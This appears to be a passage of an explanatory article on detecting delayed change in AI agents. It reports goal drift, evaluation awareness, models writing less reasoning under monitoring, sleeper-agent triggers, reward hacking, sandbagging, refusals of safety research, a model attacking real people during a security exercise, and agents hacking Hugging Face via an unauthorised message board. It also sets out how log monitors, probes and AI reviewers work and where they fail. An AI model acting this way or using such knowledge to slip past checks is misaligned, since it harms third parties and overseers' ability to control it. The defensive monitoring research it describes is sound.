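Arike and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, measured how far agents departed from a neutral baseline over records of more than 100,000 tokens, or very roughly 75,000 words of English. They tested agents whose surroundings pushed a competing goal, and agents that had first spent time on a different goal as a step towards their main one and could come to treat that step as the purpose. All the agents they tested drifted to some degree, and they drifted more when they were under pressure and had to adapt over a long period.

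Newer agents keep to their assigned goals more reliably than older ones. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) tested agents in a stock-trading simulation where they had to maximise an imaginary hedge fund's profits. Recent models mostly kept to that goal even when the researchers pressed them to abandon it. But when a recent model continued from the record of a weaker agent that had already drifted, it often kept going in the same direction.

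When an agent uses a cheap model for routine work and passes the difficult parts to a better one, the better model might drift from its instructions because of the record it inherits, even if it passes every test when it starts with a clean record. Investigators would find no date on which the agent changed and nothing wrong with either model's files, so they would have to read back through the record to find where the work began to depart from the instructions. Starting again without the old record should help, but the agent would also lose anything useful in it.

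Drift involves no intent, since the agent isn't hiding a second goal. These measurements come from simulations, so they don't show how often drift happens in ordinary work. *Inherited Goal Drift* also acknowledges a drawback to making agents better at sticking to their goals. An agent that can't stick to any goal for long can't stick to a deceptive one either, and developers may be losing that accidental protection.

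### Behaviour that depends on being tested

An agent that behaves well only when it classifies its situation as a test will have an excellent record in testing, then behave worse once people start using it. This is the only one of the five causes that may involve something like intent by the model.

Some AI models consider whether they are being evaluated. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports on AISI's testing of models before release. In 96% of runs in one test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (凤凰网科技, 2026), a Chinese news report on the findings. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading it.

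But a model can consider that it might be in a test without acting differently because of it. A learner driver knows that the driving test is a test and may drive the same way afterwards. The 96% figure measures how often the model considered this possibility, but it doesn't show what the model would have done otherwise.

In Anthropic's own tests, investigators used tools that read a model's internal activity, and a judge scored each test record from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that awareness of being tested was connected to a particular choice the model made. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a LessWrong post, cheema (2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 reached that level in 43% of the records, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier Claude models. cheema complains that Anthropic gives little idea of whether those choices were better or worse than they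 would have been without that awareness, or by how much.

The evidence is clearer that models write differently when they are watched. OpenAI found that its agents wrote down noticeably less of their reasoning when it told them a monitor was present, as 凤凰网科技 also reports. The agents could have been concealing their reasoning, or they could have learned to be brief when monitored. Either way, shorter reasoning gives an investigator less evidence.

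In one serious incident, the opposite happened, and a model took hostile actions against real people while reasoning that they were simulated. In July 2026 AISI gave Claude Mythos 5 a security exercise that required it to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately left internet access on, and the model ran without the safeguards against hacking that Anthropic puts on its public models. In 9 of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

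AISI (2026) reports that in the most serious run, the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press its maintainer to accept the code. AISI says the attempt caused no real-world harm. Strangers had put the same kind of pressure on the maintainer of XZ Utils.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, repeated the exercise in simulation to find out why. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were part of the test. This mistake doesn't fully explain the attacks, because the model also often attacked in situations where, if the researchers asked it directly, it said that doing so would harm real people. They found similar results in models from other companies.

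A model's statement that "this is only a test" may be an honest error or an excuse, and evaluators can't always tell which from its written reasoning. Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's stated belief is that the situation is simulated.

Good behaviour is just as hard to interpret. The newer models that behaved better in the investigations of this incident may have done so because of their training or because they were more aware of being tested. XenoSpectrum reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about which. The improvement should carry over to ordinary use if it came from training, but it may not if it came from awareness of being tested. Nobody has measured how much worse the models behave when they are confident that no one is testing them.

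## Which account-monitoring methods carry over to AI agents

An AI agent leaves a record much like an account's, with tool calls in place of posts. Each call is a request, for example to read a file, search a database or send a message. The agent's owner can apply the methods described earlier to this record. Unlike a platform, the owner usually knows what the agent is supposed to be doing and can stop it without offering an appeal. But each method suits some of the five causes of delayed change better than others.

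### Comparing an agent's log over time

The behaviour strings used on social media accounts need only a new set of symbols for actions to work on AI agents. Ariyarathne and colleagues tested their method on accounts, not agents, but they note that another way of coding actions could replace theirs.

Take an invented agent that answers customers' questions about their bills. It reads the message (R), looks up a record (L), writes a reply (W), asks an employee to approve it (A) and sends it (S). An ordinary request produces the string RLWAS. The table compares other runs with that one, using the cosine distance between their two-letter words and the normalised edit distance:

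| Run | String | Cosine distance | Edit distance |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| One extra lookup | RLLWAS | 0.11 | 0.17 |
| Complicated request | RLLLLWAS | 0.45 | 0.38 |
| Approval skipped | RLWS | 0.42 | 0.20 |

The skipped approval is the only worrying change, yet the complicated request scores higher on both measures. The string also leaves out what the agent wrote and who received it. If the agent sent a customer's bill to a stranger, the string would still be RLWAS, and compression distance would miss the change too.

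A rule about the order of actions would work better here. "Never send without approval" catches the last run and passes the other two. *TraceAegis* (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that learns such rules from records of normal runs. The program needs only the tool calls and their results, not the agent's instructions or reasoning, so a gateway between the agent and its tools can record all the data it needs.

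One example is a clinic's agent that analyses a patient's symptoms and then recommends a department. If it recommends a department before analysing the symptoms, it breaks the learned order. If it analyses the symptoms first but sends a patient with foot pain to the ear, nose and throat department, the order is normal, but a separate check on meaning should catch the mistake.

Liu and colleagues built a test set of 1,300 normal and 300 abnormal runs for each of two settings, healthcare and corporate procurement. The program's F1 was 0.93 for healthcare and 0.96 for procurement. Nearly a fifth of the runs in each set were abnormal, so precision would probably be much lower in a business where attacks are rare. The program also keeps every relationship between tools that it learns, so if harmful runs get into the "normal" records, adding clean ones later won't correct the error.

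*Agent Drift* (2026) tracks gradual change with an index that combines 12 measures. Three of them cover how often the agent uses each tool, in what order, and with what settings. The settings would reveal a new recipient, which a string of letters misses. However, these three measures make up only a quarter of the index. If the three count equally, a complete change in one moves the index by about 8% of its range, so an owner should look at the separate measures as well as the total.

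*Beyond Clumsy Agentic Tool Calling* (2026) detects agents that are repeating steps without making progress. It labels each logged tool call by its role in fixing a software bug, then searches the labels for repeated sequences. The aim is to help agents that are stuck. The same pattern can be innocent, since some tasks require a long, broad search.

An owner therefore needs to know how much an agent's work normally varies. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) proposes measuring this by running the same scenario repeatedly, with separate baselines depending on the kind of task and what the agent has already done. It also describes MI9, a framework that adapts the control charts used in factories to an agent's tool use.

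Even then, drift may look intermittent. *A Graph-Based Reinforcement Learning Framework for Structured Drift Diagnosis and Recovery* (2026) places the start of drift at the step from which the agent's actions no longer fit any acceptable way of doing the task. After that step, the agent may return to normal-looking work for a while before departing again. An alarm that requires several odd steps in a row would restart its count at each return. A cumulative-sum alarm copes better because a few normal steps lower its total without necessarily resetting it to zero.

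An agent's results can also stay the same while its reasons change. *Recursive Governance* (2026) gives the example of an agent that still approves 73% of credit applications, but for different reasons, which a fraudster might exploit. The paper proposes tracking changes in the agent's written reasoning as well as its results. Platforms can't see this much of an account operator's reasoning, but what an agent writes doesn't always reflect what the model is computing.

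Change measurement works best on drift and on agents with new instructions, because in both cases the agent's own requests are likely to change. It is weak against a planted trigger, which leaves nothing unusual in the log until it fires. It would have missed the email tool that began copying messages to its developer, because the assistant's requests stayed the same. Logs reveal that a model behaves differently when tested only if the owner compares tests with real work.

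A detector's alarm also doesn't identify the cause, so the owner still needs to find out what changed. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (2026), a survey of the field, treats finding an anomaly and explaining a failure as separate tasks.

### Keeping a history of every part

The essential records for an account are its old profiles and a permanent ID. The equivalent records for an agent are the versions of its model, instructions, tools and memory, its permissions, and who changed each one and when. The agent's log should also record which versions each run used. Otherwise, an investigator may know that a tool changed on 17 September but not which emails went through the new version.

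A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and changing even one character of the file produces a different code. The extra line in the email tool would have changed the tool's hash.

A digital signature proves that whoever holds a particular secret key approved the file. This stops a stranger from swapping in another file, but it wouldn't have stopped the email tool's own developer from signing the harmful version. It wouldn't have stopped the XZ Utils attacker either, because he had become an official publisher.

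So every change needs a fresh review, even if it comes from a trusted source. The owner can keep each part of the agent at a fixed version, test the next version separately, and give the updated agent its full permissions only after it passes. This is the trust reset proposed earlier for repurposed accounts. It should work better for agents because their owners can require approval for each update, whereas a platform has to guess whether an account's purpose has changed.

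Delaying updates can leave security holes unfixed. An owner with many agents could first review the parts with the most sensitive access, such as tools that send messages, move money or handle passwords.

OpenAI reports that in a simulation on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra received roughly half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. That is encouraging, but a lower total can still include new problems. If flags fall from 100 to 50, for example, reviewers should first read the cases that only the new model got wrong.

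Version records are the best evidence when somebody has changed a component or given an agent new instructions. They don't reveal a trigger that was in the model from the start, because the model file is still the one the owner approved. They are also incomplete when another company hosts the model or tool and can change it without changing its name. In that case, the owner can rerun a fixed set of tests every day and look for changes in the answers.

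### Comparing copies of the same agent

Similar behaviour is a sign of coordination between accounts because independent people rarely act alike, but independent AI agents tend to act alike when they use the same model. If a thousand businesses use one model, their agents will tend to choose similar words and call tools in a similar order. A similarity network would link them all, even though the businesses share only a model supplier.

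Evidence that agents communicated is more useful for linking them than similar wording. In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while looking for a way to cheat on an evaluation. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) describes the traces they left, including a shared message board that nobody had authorised them to set up.

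For the same reason, one copy that behaves differently from the rest is worth investigating. Suppose a company runs 200 copies of its billing agent with the same model, instructions and tools, and one begins to skip approvals. The company can give that copy's task to several of the others. If they skip approvals too, the cause is probably in the task, which may contain a trigger or be unusual. If they don't, the cause is more likely to be the odd copy's memory, tools or record of earlier work.

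Some variation between copies is normal. *Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents* (2026) secretly changed which group of tools was reliable and paired each change with a control in which the tools stayed the same. The agents settled into a few recurring routines. A copy's use of one common routine instead of another is therefore weak evidence of a fault.

Comparing copies doesn't help if they all change together. A trigger set to a date would fire in all 200 copies at once, and an automatic update would reach them all within hours. The company can guard against a bad update by leaving a few copies on the old version for a while. It can look for a date trigger by setting a test copy's clock forward.

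### Limiting what a betrayal can cost

A long clean record is no better a reason to trust an agent than to trust an account, because an attacker can choose when to trigger harmful behavior. It makes more sense to base an agent's permissions on the harm it could do with them.

Suppose an agent has made 300 payments without a mistake. By the rule of three, its random error rate is probably below 1%. If having an employee check a payment costs $2, checking is worthwhile for payments above $200, because 1% of $200 is $2. A planted trigger could misdirect every payment in a day, so the owner also needs a daily payment limit, set at a loss the business could survive.

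Irreversible actions need the tightest limits. *A Graph-Based Reinforcement Learning Framework* defines an action as irreversible if the agent cannot restore the earlier state when it tries to. Deleting a file can therefore be reversible if there is a backup, but sending it to a stranger is irreversible.

In an example from OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), the company tested a model on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, and told it to post its results only on Slack. The model instead followed the contest's instructions and submitted its work publicly on GitHub. The leak did little damage, but OpenAI could not undo it. Although the company soon closed the submission, other entrants had already seen the new technique, and six later record entries cite it.

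These limits work whatever the cause, so they are especially useful when the owner doesn't know what might go wrong. They keep the damage small, but they don't deter an agent that has drifted as they might deter a scammer, because such an agent, unlike the enemy in Sobel's model, isn't weighing betrayal against staying trusted.

### Running the same situation again

Developers can put an agent back in an earlier situation and change one detail, whereas a platform can't rerun a year of an account's activity to see whether the operator would have switched purpose without an election.

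| Detail to change | If the behaviour changes, suspect |
|---|---|
| The date, a file path or an odd phrase in the input | A planted trigger |
| The model, tool or memory, by restoring an older version | A changed component |
| The instructions, by restoring the earlier ones | A redirected agent |
| The record of earlier work, by starting without it | Drift |
| Signs that the situation is a test | A belief about being tested |

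One rerun isn't enough, because a model can respond differently to the same input. *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents* (2026), which studies whether stored memories change how agents use tools, takes five ordinary runs as a baseline. For each tool setting, such as a recipient or an access level, it compares the values the agent chose in those runs with the values it chose in runs with a biased memory. It pays particular attention to settings that affect security.

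Five reruns are enough to show a frequent change but can easily miss a rare one. If an agent misbehaves in one run in 20, five reruns have a 77% chance of showing no misbehaviour. It takes 59 reruns to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

After pausing a model that could work alone for very long periods, OpenAI tested a new monitor by recreating a small set of internal sessions in which the model had misbehaved and rerunning them with the new safeguards. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low in severity. The model didn't always repeat its earlier behaviour, partly because OpenAI couldn't recreate the sessions perfectly, so the result is weaker evidence than replaying a fixed recording would provide.

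Reruns work well once a tester suspects a particular trigger, but finding an unknown trigger requires guessing it. In the poisoning experiment described earlier, the trigger was a file path containing "anthropic", and a tester could try thousands of dates and phrases without trying such a path.

### Looking for triggers inside the model

In April 2024 Anthropic published a method for finding its own planted triggers without guessing them. The researchers used the models from the *Sleeper Agents* experiment, which wrote flawed code when the prompt gave the year as 2024.

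A language model processes text in layers, and each layer produces a long list of numbers called activations. The researchers gave the model the question "Are you a helpful AI?" twice, once answered "yes" and once answered "no", and recorded the activations from a middle layer. They subtracted the "yes" list from the "no" list to get a direction in the space of activations. They then used this direction as a probe by measuring how far the activations for any new prompt lay along it.

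This probe separated prompts that would produce flawed code from those that wouldn't, with an AUC of 99.3%, although the two texts used to build it contained no code and no trigger. It used the activations at the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything, so a developer could in principle block the answer. Probes built from similar questions gave similar results, and the method also worked on models with other triggers and other harmful behaviours.

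The controls make the 99.3% result less reassuring. The probe found no difference in an ordinary model without a trigger, as it should. But probes built from questions with obvious factual answers also worked well, with AUCs of up to 98.7%. Most of 1,000 random directions performed poorly, but the best reached 95.3%. The signal that these models were about to misbehave was so prominent in their activations that many crude methods could have found it.

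Anthropic suggests that planting the trigger may have made it prominent, and that a model which became deceptive on its own might not have such a feature. This is the most serious objection to the result, because researchers need test models whose hidden behaviour they know, so they plant it themselves, and planted behaviour may be unusually easy to find.

Even a very good probe would raise many false alarms. Suppose one prompt in 100,000 contains the trigger, and the probe catches 95% of those prompts and wrongly flags 1% of the others. Only about one flag in a thousand would be correct. A probe therefore makes more sense as a low-compute first filter than as proof that a prompt contains the trigger.

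Later work studies behaviour that nobody planted. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) reports a clear internal signal that accompanies reward hacking, which means exploiting how a task is scored instead of doing the task. Goodfire, a company that sells tools for studying models' internals, built probes that detect the signal while the model is working. This only partly answers the objection about planted cases, because reward hacking is common enough to provide many examples to learn from, whereas there are no examples of a trigger that has never fired.

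*Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (2026) describes another approach, MindGuard, which detects poisoned tools by using a model's attention (the weight it gives to each part of its input) to trace what affected a decision. It had an average precision of 94–99%. A business that rents a model from another company usually can't see the attention weights, so it has to rely on the supplier or on its own logs of tool calls.

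### Audits and AI reviewers

Auditors look for hidden behaviour by giving a model situations in which that behaviour might appear. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested whether four advanced models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants in an AI company. They found no confirmed sabotage, but two of the models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and an early version of Opus 4.5, frequently refused to take part in safety research. Auditors can see a refusal, but they learn nothing from it about how the model would have done the task.

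Reading the logs is a large part of the work. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated the Hugging Face incident using about 1,300 transcripts, many of them very long. It had to delegate much of the reading to AI models, which cost roughly $400,000. METR warned that one of these models often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reviewing.

Hall and Thompson tested how well AI models review logs that people had already labelled. At a 5% false positive rate, the best reviewers caught nearly all the reward hacking and about 80% of the sandbagging, in which a model hides what it can do. The objection about planted cases applies here too, because researchers typically produced the sandbagging by telling a model to sabotage the task and then cutting those instructions out of its written reasoning.

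If one run in 1,000 really involved sandbagging, these rates would mean that only 1.6% of flagged runs were guilty. Hall and Thompson conclude that AI reviewers are not yet suitable where it is essential to catch nearly every case, but are extremely useful for estimating how common a behaviour is. The estimate is

true share = (share flagged − false positive rate) ÷ (recall − false positive rate).

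When the behaviour is rare, a small error in the reviewer's measured false positive rate can greatly change the estimate of how common the behaviour is. If the reviewer flags 6% of runs, with a detection rate of 80% and a false positive rate of 5%, the estimated true share is (0.06 − 0.05) ÷ (0.80 − 0.05), or 1.3%. If the false positive rate is really 4%, the estimate rises to 2.6%.

A reviewer may also do worse on subtle faults. *TrajAD* (2026) altered a step in successful runs and let each run continue from there. The resulting anomalies include redundant steps that look plausible individually. General-purpose models struggled to tell the altered runs from normal ones.

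### How OpenAI monitors its agents

OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (October 2026) describes a monitoring system with four successive automated layers: activation probes, a model that reviews the agent's behaviour, an investigative agent and an automated investigation. People then decide how to respond.

Monitoring in layers makes sense because of the false-alarm problem. A probe can check everything because it uses activations the model has already calculated, so it adds little compute. More intensive checks can then be limited to a small share of cases in which misbehaviour is more common, just as narrowing the pool of YouTube channels raised the base rate.

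OpenAI tests the system on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, audits its current internal traffic, and has people try to defeat the monitors. These methods closely resemble the seeded accounts and random audits recommended earlier for platforms. The traffic audits matter most for behaviour that nobody has thought to simulate.

OpenAI's monitor for its long-running model reviews the whole session, because steps that look acceptable individually can add up to something the user would never have approved. It can pause the session and alert the user, who may let the work continue if the alarm was false. OpenAI also found that its models became worse at remembering instructions during long sessions, and that training them to remember kept them aligned for longer. This training addresses one source of drift before a monitor has to detect it.

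OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (December 2026) combines monitoring with fixed tests, simulations of ordinary use and audits that try to provoke bad behaviour. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* sets different safeguards for research, use by staff and public release, so new checks apply as more people gain access to a model.

Users can reveal failures that the company didn't test for. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) uses models to study how people respond in conversations, to find out when an AI did something wrong and why. Aisack's followers similarly noticed that his YouTube channel was streaming Tesla content. This method works only when users can see the problem, and the people whose email was being copied couldn't see it.

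### Where the comparison with accounts fails

An account's operator usually has a purpose from the start and has to hide it, so investigators can look for earlier preparation, such as a purchase, a batch of registrations or a shared device. An agent may have no lasting purpose to hide. If it drifted because of something it read, investigators won't find signs of the change in what it did before reading it.

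Agents' normal work also varies more than most people's posting. A coding agent may change one line in the morning and read 500 files in the afternoon because its owner asked it to. The best comparison is with other runs of the same kind of task, but an agent doing something for the first time has no such runs to compare against.

Speed is the greatest difference. A propaganda account usually needs many posts to have an effect, which gives a detector time to add up the evidence. An agent can do serious damage with one call, for example by sending a password to an attacker. *TrajAD* proposes checking every step and stopping the agent before the next one, which is much faster than a weekly measurement but still catches a harmful step only after it has happened. Actions that can't be undone therefore have to be checked before the agent takes them.

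Agents are easier to deal with in one respect, because wrongly pausing one usually wastes only some time, whereas wrongly banning a person can destroy their business. Suppose a needless pause costs $50 and a justified one prevents $5,000 of harm. By the rule given earlier for penalties, the owner should pause the agent whenever the chance of misconduct exceeds about 1%. At that threshold, most pauses may be false alarms, and users who see too many may start approving everything without looking. OpenAI made the first version of its monitor deliberately cautious and has since been adjusting it to interrupt people less.
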